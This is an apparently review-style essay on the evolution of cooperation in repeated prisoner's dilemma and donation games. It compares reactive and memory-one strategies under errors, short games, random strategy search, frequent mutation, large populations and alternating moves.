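Sun and colleagues found that, without errors, 𝓛 has a minimum of about 4.9 near δ = 0.9. In very short games, TFT players have little time to return cooperation or punish defection. When nobody makes mistakes, repetition beyond ten rounds hardly matters.

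Errors make long games much worse for this set because TFT pairs spend a growing share of the game in retaliation. The best length falls to about five rounds at an error rate of 1% and about three at 10%. In a well-mixed population of 50 with ε = 0.01, b/c has to exceed about 7 in games of ten rounds and about 130 in games of a hundred. At ε = 0.1 and a hundred rounds, no benefit is large enough. Frequent errors and long games together are therefore the worst case for deterministic reactive players, although Sun and colleagues describe reactive strategies as the more robust kind under noise.

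### Where memory-one strategies take over

The deterministic memory-one set has 32 strategies, 16 rules with two possible opening moves each. The next table compares the two sets using the same sum.

| 1/𝓛 | Reactive | Memory-one |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, 1.4 rounds (δ = 0.3) | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| No errors, 2 rounds | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| No errors, 10 rounds | 0.205 | 0.404 |
| No errors, infinite game | 0.200 | 0.452 |
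| Vanishingly rare errors, infinite game | 0 | 0.242 |
| ε = 0.4, 2 rounds | 0.005 | 0.004 |

Without errors, reactive and memory-one strategies favour cooperation equally at δ of about 0.36, or roughly 1.6 expected rounds, and memory-one strategies favour it more in all longer games. With errors, the tie occurs at a longer game length. In games averaging two rounds, reactive strategies favour cooperation more once the error rate passes a threshold between 10% and 15%. In games averaging ten rounds, they do so only above 40%, where players choose almost at random.

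This boundary fits the pattern that Sun and colleagues describe, but where noise gives reactive strategies the advantage, neither set helps cooperation much. At ε = 0.4 and two rounds, 𝓛 is about 200 for reactive strategies and 260 for memory-one strategies. At these values, repetition fails to make cooperation succeed with either set in a well-mixed population of 50, however large the benefit.

Reactive strategies have a consistent advantage both when games almost always end after a round or two and when moves are nearly random. In both cases, 1/𝓛 is close to δ²(1 − 2ε)²/2 for the reactive set and to three quarters of that for the memory-one set. The little reciprocity that occurs comes from players responding to their partner's last move. Reactive players respond to it in the same way whatever they did themselves, but some memory-one players copy it after cooperating and do the opposite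 after defecting, so their responses partly cancel out.

In long games with rare errors, the memory-one set has an advantage over the reactive set because more of its rules keep cooperating with themselves despite mistakes. Without errors, all eight rules that continue mutual cooperation cooperate fully with themselves if they open with cooperation. With rare errors, only three still do: ALLC, WSLS and (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after mutual defection. This is why 1/𝓛 falls from 0.45 to 0.24. ALLC is the only reactive rule among the three, and ALLD exploits it.

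𝓛 locates the benefit at which selection starts to favour cooperation, but a better 𝓛 does not guarantee much more cooperation at a given benefit. Because selection is weak, the average cooperation rate stays close to one half on either side of that point. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) makes the related point that, on networks, a critical benefit-to-cost ratio only partly describes how well a population structure supports cooperation.

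### Randomness and the reputation of WSLS

Sun and colleagues conclude that deterministic strategies tend to sustain cooperation better than stochastic ones. This seems to contradict Baek and colleagues, who found the reverse for reactive strategies when the cost of cooperation is low, because randomness makes generous strategies possible.

Much of the conflict comes from the treatment of errors. If players draw both reactive probabilities at random between 0 and 1, 𝓛 is about 9 in the infinite game without errors. The deterministic set does better, with an 𝓛 of 5. But an error rate of 1% makes 𝓛 infinite for the deterministic set and hardly changes it for the stochastic one, since most stochastic players already behave unpredictably. Baek and colleagues studied the infinite game with 1% errors, where randomness helps reactive players under weak selection too.

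Cooperation rates also depend on selection strength. Baek and colleagues compared them under strong selection, which lets a population stay with a successful generous strategy for a long time. Under weak selection, the population spends hardly more time on such a strategy than on any other, so the average over the whole set determines the cooperation rate. For memory-one strategies, both studies found more cooperation with the deterministic set, at least when the cost of cooperation is low.

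The other apparent contradiction concerns WSLS's reputation for being suited to noise. That reputation is based on long games in which errors are rare enough for a pair to recover from one before the next occurs. In the infinite game with rare errors, the memory-one set has a better indicator than the reactive set.

WSLS loses its advantage when errors are frequent and games are short. At ε = 0.2 and two expected rounds, WSLS is an equilibrium only if b is at least 6.6 times c, while a cooperative reactive equilibrium requires b to be at least 3.3 times c. The indicator also measures a whole set of strategies rather than its best member. WSLS is one of 16 rules, and many of the others exploit cooperators or fail to restore cooperation after a mistake.

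### Remembering two or three rounds

Players can also base their moves on more than the last round. A reactive-n strategy responds to the partner's last n moves, and a memory-n strategy responds to both players' last n moves. With two rounds of memory, there are 16 deterministic reactive strategies and 65,536 deterministic memory-n strategies. With three rounds, there are 256 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

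The Max Planck Society's *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025) reports that William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012) showed that remembering more than one's opponent gives no strategic edge. This result gave longer memory a poor reputation, and many later studies considered only one round of memory. But the result concerns what a player can earn against a given opponent. In an evolving population, it also matters which strategies survive and how well their users cooperate with each other.

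Sun and colleagues found that longer memory can raise cooperation in evolving populations, mainly when the continuation probability δ is high. The advantage shrinks in short games, partly because a strategy with n rounds of memory cannot use all of it until n rounds have passed, which happens with probability δⁿ. For three rounds of memory, this probability is 73% at δ = 0.9 but only 12.5% at δ = 0.5. Until then, the players depend on their opening moves. As with one round of memory, memory-n strategies typically produce more cooperation when errors are rare and games are long, and reactive-n strategies produce more in noisy or short games.

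*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* explains what a longer memory adds in the infinite game. For two rounds, it proves that a reactive strategy is a partner, one that sustains full cooperation as an equilibrium, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- it always cooperates after two cooperations by the other player;
- after one cooperation and one defection, it cooperates with probability at most 1 − c/(2b), averaged over the two possible orders;
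- after two defections, it cooperates with probability at most 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the two limits are 5/6 and 2/3, so a partner strategy can forgive most single defections but not all of them. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it ignores a single mistake. But it breaks the second condition, because it always cooperates after one defection. Another player can defect in every other round, receive b in all rounds and lose c in only half of them, which gives b − c/2 per round instead of b − c.

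The order of the two moves does not affect the equilibrium conditions, but it did matter in the evolutionary simulations. These used populations of 100 playing a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and each mutant's probabilities were drawn at random. The strategies that lasted longest were more likely to defect if the other player had defected in the last round than if they had defected in the round before it. Mutants almost never cooperate with certainty after full cooperation, and among such imperfect partners, those that punish immediately are more resilient.

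Cooperation rose as memory length increased from one to three rounds, for both reactive-n and memory-n strategies. The gain was much smaller for reactive players who only count the other player's recent cooperative moves and ignore their order. The same paper shows mathematically that a longer memory increases the share of reactive strategies that are partners relative to the share that sustain mutual defection. Random mutation is then more likely to produce partners, which may explain why memory helps.

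The simulations used the infinite game, so they support the long-game part of Sun and colleagues' finding but do not test the short-game part. The same limit applies to Nowak's finding that two rounds of memory helped populations resolve dilemmas with extreme payoffs. In one of these dilemmas, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 41 for exploiting a cooperator and −40 for being exploited. Nowak separately tested players with one round of memory in games that stop with probability 0.001 after each round. The results were essentially unchanged, but such games last a thousand rounds on average.

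## Why a smaller set of strategies can do better than a larger one

The memory-one set contains every reactive strategy, but players have to find good strategies before they can use them. Schmid and colleagues showed that players who search at random often do better with the reactive set because it is smaller.

### What extra memory is worth against a fixed partner

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proves that in an endlessly repeated game, a longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed opponent with a shorter one. Suppose player X remembers one round and player Y remembers two. X's next move depends only on the last round, so Y can replace each response with its average over earlier rounds. For example, Y might cooperate after mutual cooperation only if both players had also cooperated in the round before.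 If that were true for 80% of the rounds of mutual cooperation, Y could instead cooperate with probability 0.8 after every one. Each outcome would then occur as often as before, and both players would earn the same.

The same averaging works if X is reactive and Y uses a memory-one strategy. X's next move does not depend on X's own last move, so Y can ignore X's last move too and respond only to Y's own last move. In the donation game, Y can ignore both moves, because always cooperating or always defecting is a best reply to any reactive strategy. Lesigang and colleagues note that their shortcut fails against partners who also use their own past moves. In the donation game, remembering one's own last move can therefore help only against a partner who also remembers their own. Lesigang and colleagues also report that Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) extended Press and Dyson's result to games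 with discounting, so it covers games that can end.

These results do not cover what players earn against others who use the same strategy, which matters in an evolving population. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) makes this objection to Press and Dyson, and adds that players with longer memories can recognize opponents who share their strategy by how those opponents respond, and treat others differently. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) also notes that a long-memory strategy's payoff against itself may depend on its memory.

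### Two players who learn by trial

Schmid and colleagues studied pairs in which both players keep changing their strategies. Each player has a fixed strategy set, which may be memory-one, reactive or unconditional. An unconditional strategy is a single probability of cooperating in every round. The players start with random strategies from their sets. At each step one of them, chosen at random, tries a new random strategy from the same set. If the old strategy earns π against the partner's current one and the new strategy earns π′, the player switches with probability

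1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where β is the selection strength. With b = 1, a player at β = 100 accepts a strategy that earns 0.05 more in 99.3% of cases. At β = 10 this falls to 62%, and at β = 1 to 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. Payoffs are those of the infinite donation game, and Schmid and colleagues averaged them over a billion steps.

The table shows their results at β = 100 as payoffs per round with b = 1.

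| c/b | Reactive player with a memory-one partner | Memory-one player with a reactive partner | Each of two memory-one players | Each of two reactive players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.566 | 0.559 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.478 | 0.382 |
| 0.3 | 0.288 | 0.248 | 0.322 | 0.267 |
| 0.4 | 0.205 | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.091 | 0.135 | 0.114 |
| 0.6 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.067 |

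When a reactive player meets a memory-one player at c/b = 0.2, the reactive player earns 0.40 and the memory-one player 0.38. The reactive player earns more at every cost from 0.1 to 0.9. But two memory-one players earn 0.48 each, compared with 0.38 for two reactive players, and they also earn more at every cost.

The payoffs imply that, at c/b = 0.2, two memory-one players cooperate in about 60% of moves and two reactive players in about 48%. In a mixed pair, the memory-one player cooperates in about 50% of moves and the reactive player in about 48%. The player who cooperates less always earns more in the donation game, so this difference of two percentage points accounts for the reactive player's whole lead over its partner, even though the memory-one set raises cooperation.

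### The memory dilemma

Schmid and colleagues next asked which strategy set would spread in a large population. They assumed that memory changes much more slowly than strategies, as a biological trait might. Players meet at random and earn the average payoffs from the learning simulations, and a strategy set becomes more common when its players earn more than the population average.

A "memory dilemma" arises when the players who do best among themselves cannot resist players with a different strategy set. For memory-one and reactive players, this means that

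- a reactive player with a memory-one partner earns more than two memory-one players earn each;
- two memory-one players earn more each than two reactive players do.

This is the case at c/b = 0.5 in the table. A lone reactive player among memory-one players earns 0.142, while the others earn 0.135 from each other. Reactive players therefore spread until everyone is reactive and earns 0.114. A lone memory-one player would then earn only 0.091, so the population cannot return. The choice between the two sets is a prisoner's dilemma, since each player does better with the reactive set, whatever the partner has, but both would do better if they both had the memory-one set.

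At c/b = 0.2 the dilemma is weaker. A reactive player among memory-one players earns 0.402, while memory-one players earn 0.478 from each other, so neither type can invade the other and the outcome depends on the starting mix. With the payoffs in the table, memory-one players take over if they start as more than about 6% of the population. This threshold rises to about 36% at c/b = 0.3 and more than 80% at c/b = 0.4. At c/b = 0.1 memory-one players take over from any starting share.

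The outcome also depends on the selection strength, β. At β = 1, unconditional players take over whatever the cost. At β = 10, the population ends up with reactive players, unconditional players or a mixture of the two, but never with memory-one players. In an example at c/b = 0.6, everyone becomes reactive and earns 0.140, although two memory-one players would earn 0.154 each. Memory-one players can persist only if selection is strong and the cost of cooperation is low. Even at β = 1000, a reactive player earns more than a memory-one partner at every cost of 0.2 or above, and at c/b = 0.4 a population can settle on either set.

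The dilemma also arises with more than one round of memory. At β = 10, Schmid and colleagues found that memory-one players earn more than their memory-two partners, although two memory-two players earn more together than two memory-one players. They also found the dilemma in many other prisoner's dilemmas and in snowdrift games, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) suggests a related asymmetry in a different model. Rivals, which never earn less than their co-player, can do well with a short memory, while cooperation seems to need a longer one.

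### What random draws produce

Schmid and colleagues attribute the dilemma to the strategies that a random search finds. When they drew a million random pairs of strategies, the cooperation rates of memory-one players clustered around one half, while reactive and unconditional players more often cooperated nearly always or nearly never. This difference remained after ten steps of learning.

Randomly drawn reactive strategies are less likely than unconditional ones to have very low or very high cooperation rates, and memory-one strategies are less likely still. Suppose the partner cooperates at random in half the rounds, and each of the player's cooperation probabilities is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An unconditional player has one such probability, so its chance of cooperating in at most 10% of rounds is 10%. A reactive player's rate is the average of two probabilities, p and q, and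 is that low in only 2% of cases. A memory-one player's rate depends on four probabilities and is that low in only 0.7% of cases. For each type of player, a rate of 90% or more is as likely as a rate of 10% or less.

A learner usually does best by defecting almost all the time. Against a reactive partner in the infinite game, this is the best reply unless p − q exceeds c/b. If the partner's p and q are drawn at random, p − q is at most c/b in 68% of cases at c/b = 0.2 and in 87.5% at c/b = 0.5. In these cases, a learner with the reactive set tends to find a strategy close to ALLD sooner than a learner with the memory-one set, whose extra probabilities bring no benefit.

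When both players have the memory-one set, they do better because the extra probabilities let them find strategies like WSLS, which sustain cooperation once both players have them. When the cost is low and selection is strong, this benefit outweighs the slower search. A population can also make up for a slow search by trying more strategies. In Nowak's simulations with 1,000 players and frequent mutation, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in nearly all games.

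### Changing how players draw strategies

If this explanation is right, the advantage of reactive strategies should depend on how players draw them. Schmid and colleagues tested this by changing only the drawing rule in the model.

In two of the tests, all players draw four uniform random numbers, whatever their strategy set. A memory-one player uses the four numbers unchanged. In the first test, a reactive player averages the first two numbers to get p and the last two to get q, and an unconditional player averages all four. In the second, a reactive player sets p to whichever of the first two numbers is closer to 0 or 1, and chooses q from the last two in the same way. An unconditional player uses whichever of the four is closest to 0 or 1.

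In another test, players draw every probability from a U-shaped distribution, which favors values near 0 and 1. The table gives the chance that a random strategy cooperates in at most 10% of rounds against a partner who cooperates at random half the time. The last column shows which players took over at c/b = 0.5 and β = 100.

| How players draw strategies | Unconditional | Reactive | Memory-one | Who took over |
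|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one number per probability | 10% | 2.0% | 0.7% | reactive |
| U-shaped, one number per probability | 20% | 6.7% | 3.7% | reactive |
| Four uniform numbers, averaged | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | memory-one |
| Four uniform numbers, most extreme kept | 30% | 6.0% | 0.7% | reactive |

Averaging the random numbers removed the dilemma for every cost. Memory-one players then earned the most when playing among themselves, and no other players could invade them. Keeping the more extreme number instead brought the dilemma back. Reactive players had the same memory and drew the same random numbers in both tests, so whether the dilemma appears must depend on how easily they reach extreme behavior.

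The averaging test makes extreme behavior rarer for reactive players than for memory-one players (0.1% versus 0.7% in the example with the random partner). It therefore reverses the reactive players' advantage in the search rather than just removing it. The test supports the explanation, but it doesn't show how the two kinds of player would fare if extreme strategies were equally easy for both to find.

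The U-shaped distribution had only a small effect, with memory-one players keeping their advantage at slightly higher costs than before. It makes extreme strategies more common in all three sets, but a memory-one player still has to draw more numbers than a reactive player.

Schmid and colleagues also let players go on searching until they found a strategy they would accept. This made the dilemma stronger, even though memory-one players no longer missed a chance to change strategy when they drew a bad one. Memory-one learners mostly found small improvements, while reactive and unconditional learners more often found large ones. The dilemma weakened when players copied their partner with a probability of 5% instead of trying a random strategy, and at many costs both memory-one and reactive populations were stable. A reactive player cannot copy a memory-one strategy exactly, so in the model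 the player copies the closest reactive version of the partner's behavior.

### Generosity toward a reactive partner

Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, also found that reactive learners can take advantage of memory-one learners, but for a different reason. Their players gradually adjust their probabilities of cooperating in whatever direction raises their payoff, rather than trying random strategies, so the starting strategies determine the result. The game was the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs.

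Against a partner with a fixed strategy, the reactive learner improved faster, but the memory-one learner ended with the higher payoff. When both players learned, the memory-one learner no longer had the advantage. Fujimoto and Kaneko paired a memory-one learner with a reactive one and ran 10,000 random starts. Some pairs settled on mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In every pair where one player kept exploiting the other, the exploiter was the reactive player.

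The exploiting player always defects after the partner defects, and sometimes cooperates after the partner cooperates. The exploited player

- defects after being exploited;
- cooperates after exploiting the partner;
- sometimes cooperates after mutual defection.

After a mutual defection, the exploited player eventually cooperates while the exploiter defects. The exploiter sometimes repays this by cooperating in the next round, but the exploited player defects in that round. The exploited player then makes up for the defection by cooperating, just as the exploiter goes back to defecting, so the two never cooperate in the same round.

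Both players' probabilities keep oscillating, as predator and prey numbers do. At the center of the oscillation, the exploiter cooperates 25% of the time after the partner cooperates, and the exploited player cooperates 60% of the time after mutual defection. The exploiter then averages 2.5 per round, and the exploited player averages 1, the same as it would get from mutual defection.

A reactive player can be the exploiter, because the exploiter responds to the partner's defection in the same way whatever its own last move was. The exploited player must remember its own move, because it always defects after being exploited but sometimes cooperates after mutual defection. Fujimoto and Kaneko conclude that remembering its own past moves makes a learner more generous to a defecting partner. They let one player in an exploitative reactive pair switch to memory-one strategies and learn while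 the partner's strategy stayed fixed. The learner gained, but the partner gained much more.

They also compared players who take their own last move into account only after the partner cooperated, or only after the partner defected. Players with the simpler of two such strategy sets could often exploit players with the more complex one, but the reverse never happened. In a wider comparison of 15 sets, they found only one exception.

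Schmid and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the advantage of a smaller memory does not depend on their particular learning rule, but the support is weaker than the similar outcome suggests. In Fujimoto and Kaneko's model, exploitation arises only if the payoffs from one-sided defection add up to more than the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This holds for Axelrod's payoffs, where 5 + 0 is greater than 3 + 1. In the donation game both sums equal b − c, so Fujimoto and Kaneko's learners end in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Generosity of this kind therefore can't explain why reactive players do better in Schmid and colleagues' donation game, and random search alone has to explain it.

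### Short games and frequent errors

Random search also does not explain why Sun and colleagues found that reactive strategies help cooperation more in short or noisy games. Schmid and colleagues kept δ at 1 and did not study what happens as ε rises.

The two studies also measure different things. Sun and colleagues measured how much a strategy set helps cooperation in a population where everyone has the same set. The nearest equivalent in Schmid and colleagues' study is what two players with the same set earn together, and pairs with the memory-one set nearly always earned more. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' result for long games with rare errors. Reactive players earned more in mixed pairs by cooperating less than their partners, whereas the advantage Sun and colleagues found for reactive strategies was greater cooperation.

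The advantage of reactive strategies in random search would probably shrink in short and noisy games. If most games end after one round, the payoff depends mainly on the probability of cooperating in that round. Reactive and memory-one strategies both set this probability with a single number, so random search can find an extreme value equally easily for either. Frequent errors push every player's cooperation rate toward one half, which leaves less to gain from finding an extreme strategy.

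## How population size, mutation and turn-taking change the result

Baek and colleagues found their limits on the cost of cooperation in a model with 100 players, one mutant at a time and simultaneous moves. With more players and more mutants, cooperation survives at much higher costs. When players take turns, WSLS no longer keeps a pair cooperating.

### Frequent mutation

Tkadlec and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 200 players in the infinite donation game without errors, once with reactive strategies and once with memory-one strategies. In each generation, every player either draws a new random strategy, with probability u, or considers copying a randomly chosen player. Players are more likely to copy someone with a higher payoff.

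When mutation was very rare, neither reactive nor memory-one strategies produced much cooperation at c/b above one half. With more frequent mutation, both produced substantial cooperation in that range. In populations of 100, the best mutation rates were 0.01 to 0.03 for reactive strategies and 0.03 to 0.05 for memory-one strategies. WSLS cannot explain the memory-one result, because defectors can invade it when c/b is above one half.

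Cooperation is highest at an intermediate mutation rate, u. At u = 1, everyone plays at random and the cooperation rate is exactly one half. As u falls, the cooperation rate first drops almost to zero, because ALLD does best against a random mix of strategies. It then jumps to nearly 1 when u is roughly 0.1, and falls again when u is much lower.

To find out why, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the set to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT strategy with g = 0.1, at c/b = 0.7. As in other error-free games, ALLC can drift into a GTFT population and let ALLD take over. It is much harder for GTFT to return, because the chance that a single GTFT mutant replaces ALLD shrinks exponentially with population size. They prove that if mutation is rare, a very large population spends almost all its time at ALLD. When they replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at all low mutation rates, so the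 unconditional cooperators had been causing the collapse.

Frequent mutation helps GTFT in two ways. It keeps bringing GTFT players into a population of defectors, so they more often become numerous enough to benefit from meeting each other. It also keeps a few defectors in a GTFT population, which puts ALLC players at a disadvantage because they lose c per round with a defector, while GTFT players lose only gc on average.

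The second effect is large even with few defectors. With b = 1, c = 0.7 and g = 0.1, GTFT players earn 0.63 more per round against a defector than ALLC players do. If 1% of the population always defects, GTFT's average advantage is 0.0063. At the selection strength in these simulations (β = 10), this lowers the chance that one ALLC player takes over a population of 100 from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000. In a population of 1,000, the chance is practically zero.

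Execution errors weaken this protection, because ALLC players provoke less retaliation. At ε = 0.01, ALLC earns about 0.014 more per round in a GTFT population than GTFT does, so GTFT earns more than ALLC only when defectors make up more than about 2% of the population.

Variation that is not heritable can increase cooperation too, but less than heritable variation does. Tkadlec and colleagues also let players occasionally use a random strategy that others could not copy. With the three strategies, this produced high cooperation at c/b = 0.6 but never raised the cooperation rate above one half at c/b = 0.7.

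### A thousand players

Nowak simulated larger populations by having each player choose a single partner instead of playing against everyone. Strategies again spread by copying, with β = 10 in most runs. Each of a mutant's four cooperation probabilities was drawn separately, with equal chances of being 0.0001, 0.9999 or anywhere in between.

The games cover a grid of 289 payoff combinations, in which the payoff is always 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas, especially the donation games. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, memory-one populations reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma on the grid. They fell short of the maximum mainly in snowdrift games, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the highest joint payoff usually comes from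 taking turns.

Nowak then tracked how long spells of cooperation and defection lasted in the donation game at c/b = 0.95. When mutations were rare, spells of defection lasted about 270,000 generations in populations of 100 and 80,000 in populations of 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

In populations of 100, more mutation always shortened cooperative spells, so it helped cooperation only by ending defection sooner. In populations of 1,000, more mutation could lengthen cooperative spells to about 50,000 generations, roughly 2.5 times as long as with very rare mutation. Nowak found that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift toward too much leniency, and that a diverse community of strategies slows the drift to ALLC in large populations. The calculation above fits this explanation, since a small payoff advantage has more effect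 relative to chance when there are more players.

With stronger selection (β = 100), populations of 1,000 and 10,000 cooperated at high rates up to c/b = 0.997, where the benefit is only 0.3% larger than the cost, but cooperation collapsed at 0.998. Cooperation is hard to sustain in such games because full cooperation earns each player only b − c, while defecting against a cooperator earns an extra c. Stronger selection magnifies both amounts equally. At β = 10 and c/b = 0.99, cooperation failed in populations below about 2,500, while a population of 100,000 earned 91% of the maximum payoff.

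Selection can also be too weak for cooperation to evolve. At β = 0.1 and c/b = 0.95, there was almost no cooperation at any population size, so the large-population result does not hold under the weak selection that Sun and colleagues assumed.

The result also depends on how mutants arise. When Nowak drew all probabilities uniformly, many games stayed unresolved. A mutant in these populations can differ from its parent in every response at once. García and Traulsen found less cooperation when mutation was more restricted.

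The players also have good information about payoffs. They may compare results from only one or two games, but each result is an average over infinitely many rounds. When Glynatsi and colleagues studied reactive players who compared only their payoffs from the last round, cooperation fell from 52% to 37% at b = 3c and from 98% to 51% at b = 10c. Memory-one players also cooperated less with such limited information, so assuming good information doesn't obviously favor either kind of strategy.

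### Why the sixteen deterministic strategies fail

Nowak repeated the simulations with mutants whose probabilities were all either 0.0001 or 0.9999, which leaves only the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. These populations reached the maximum payoff in some games where cooperation is easier to sustain, but in none of the prisoner's dilemmas. Deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory reached the maximum payoff in every game.

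This seems to conflict with Baek and colleagues' finding that deterministic memory-one strategies do better than stochastic ones when the cost of cooperation is low, but the two studies used different costs. WSLS resists defectors only if two rounds of mutual cooperation give a higher total payoff than one round of exploiting a partner followed by one of mutual defection. No prisoner's dilemma on the 289-game grid meets that condition, and all the donation games on it have c/b of at least one half.

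At these costs, no other deterministic memory-one strategy can replace WSLS, because none both recovers from mistakes and resists defectors. Stochastic players can do both by using intermediate probabilities, such as a generosity of a few percent, so randomness helps memory-one players here as it helps reactive ones.

### Errors and short games in large populations

Cooperation probabilities are limited to between 0.0001 and 0.9999, so no player can cooperate or defect with complete certainty. For strategies at either limit, this is the same as an execution error of 0.0001. Nowak varied this minimum error rate and found that when it reached about 0.01, the population lost efficiency in some games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas.

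The GTFT equilibrium may explain this. Its players cooperate with each other at a rate of 1 − εb/(b − c). At c/b = 0.95, this rate is 0.998 with an error floor ε of 0.0001, but 0.80 with a floor of 0.01. With the higher floor, the equilibrium disappears above c/b = 0.98, so cooperation at c/b = 0.997 requires mistakes to be very rare, at least among GTFT players.

Nowak found much the same outcomes in finite games, but those games last 1,000 rounds on average, and with a noise floor of 0.0001, about five in six contain no mistake. The simulations therefore did not test the conditions under which Sun and colleagues found the advantage shifting to reactive strategies, which were games of two or ten rounds, or error rates of 10% or more.

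Nowak did not simulate populations restricted to reactive strategies. Tkadlec and colleagues simulated both reactive and memory-one populations and found the same rise and fall with mutation rate, but they used populations of at most 200 and drew mutants uniformly. Whether reactive populations of 1,000 would also reach the maximum payoff has not been tested. The three-strategy explanation does not require players to remember their own moves, so these populations would probably cooperate much more than those in the rare-mutation studies.

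### Taking turns

Vampire bats and people often return favors later rather than exchange them at the same time. In the strictly alternating game, the players take turns, and each sees the other's last move before responding. A memory-one strategy responds to each player's most recent move. Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, found that evolution could lead to quite different strategies than in the simultaneous game, where WSLS often won.

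The next table shows what happens if players A and B have been cooperating and A defects by mistake. Forgiver is the memory-one strategy (1, 0, 1, 1), which defects only after cooperating with a defector.

| Both players use | A (mistake) | B | A | B | A | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | D | D | C | D | D | C | D |
| Forgiver | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |

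Two WSLS players recover in the simultaneous game because both look at the same two moves, so they always intend the same move. When they take turns, each looks at a different pair of moves. If A defects by mistake, B defects in response. A then sees two defections and cooperates, but B sees its own defection followed by A's cooperation and defects again. The pair cooperates in only one move out of three until another mistake happens.

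In the infinite game, two WSLS players who take turns cooperate exactly half the time, however rare the errors. The last two moves can be CC, CD, DC or DD. Without errors, CC leads to CC, while the other three follow each other in a loop. Errors move the players between CC and the loop, and all four pairs of moves are equally common in the long run, as they are for two TFT players in the simultaneous game.

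*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) calculates payoffs for 100-round games with b = 3, c = 1 and a 5% error rate. Two Forgiver players each earned 1.75 per round, compared with 1.07 for two WSLS players and 1.05 for two TFT players. Players in this model don't notice their own mistakes, so a Forgiver pair defects three times after an error rather than twice.

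### Why cooperative players must randomize

In the alternating game, a player about to move against a memory-one partner can ignore their own previous move. The partner will respond only to the new move and to the partner's own last move. If the partner has just defected, it therefore makes no difference whether the player cooperated or defected before that. In the simultaneous game, the partner is about to respond to the player's last move, so remembering it helps the player predict what the partner will do.

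*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) proves that a player facing a given memory-one partner in the infinite alternating game can replace any memory-one strategy with a reactive one without changing either player's payoff. To check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, one only has to compare it with ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat.

Turn-taking rules out WSLS as an equilibrium when players make errors. WSLS defects after CD and cooperates after DD, although the two situations offer the same choice with the same consequences. Both responses can be optimal only if cooperating and defecting are equally good, and they are not equally good against WSLS. A deterministic strategy that is better than any alternative must be reactive. TFT is the only such strategy that could sustain cooperation, and it fails because forgiving a defection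 gives a higher payoff. So in a cooperative equilibrium, players must forgive defections with a probability that makes their partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Park and colleagues give the full conditions for a cooperative equilibrium. Players must

- always intend to cooperate after the partner cooperated;
- cooperate after CD with a probability of at most 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b);
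- cooperate after DD with the probability [(1 − 2ε)(b + εc·pCD) − c] / [(1 − 2ε)(b + εc)].

These strategies form a line from GTFT, with the same generosity as in the simultaneous game, to a strategy that Park and colleagues call Stochastic Firm-but-Fair. The latter always defects after CD and randomizes only after DD. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.05, GTFT cooperates with probability 0.63 after the other player defects, and Stochastic Firm-but-Fair cooperates with probability 0.62 after mutual defection.

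Without errors, the same memory-one strategies sustain full cooperation in both versions of the game, including WSLS if b is at least 2c. The weakness of WSLS appears only after a mistake, so it has no effect here.

### What remains of the advantage of remembering one's own move

In the simultaneous game, memory-one players can sustain cooperation with WSLS, a strict equilibrium in which switching to any other strategy lowers a player's payoff. No reactive strategy offers such a cooperative equilibrium, and it disappears when players take turns. Park and colleagues show that ALLC or TFT can then drift into a population using any of the cooperative strategies on the line, so all of these cooperative strategies share the payoff tie that weakens GTFT.

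Remembering one's own move does not lower the benefit needed for cooperation. Cooperative memory-one equilibria exist only if ε is below ½(1 − c/b), and GTFT is one of them whenever this condition holds. In the example with ε = 0.05, two GTFT players cooperate in 92.5% of moves, compared with 88.6% for two Stochastic Firm-but-Fair players, because Stochastic Firm-but-Fair never forgives a first defection.

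In evolutionary simulations with 100 memory-one players and rare mutation, Park and colleagues found almost no difference between the simultaneous and alternating games when players made no errors. With 2% errors, the alternating game led to less cooperation, especially at intermediate benefits. Cooperative players in the alternating game nearly always cooperated after their co-player cooperated, whatever they had done themselves, and they cooperated about two thirds of the time after mutual defection. They thus behaved much more like GTFT than like WSLS.

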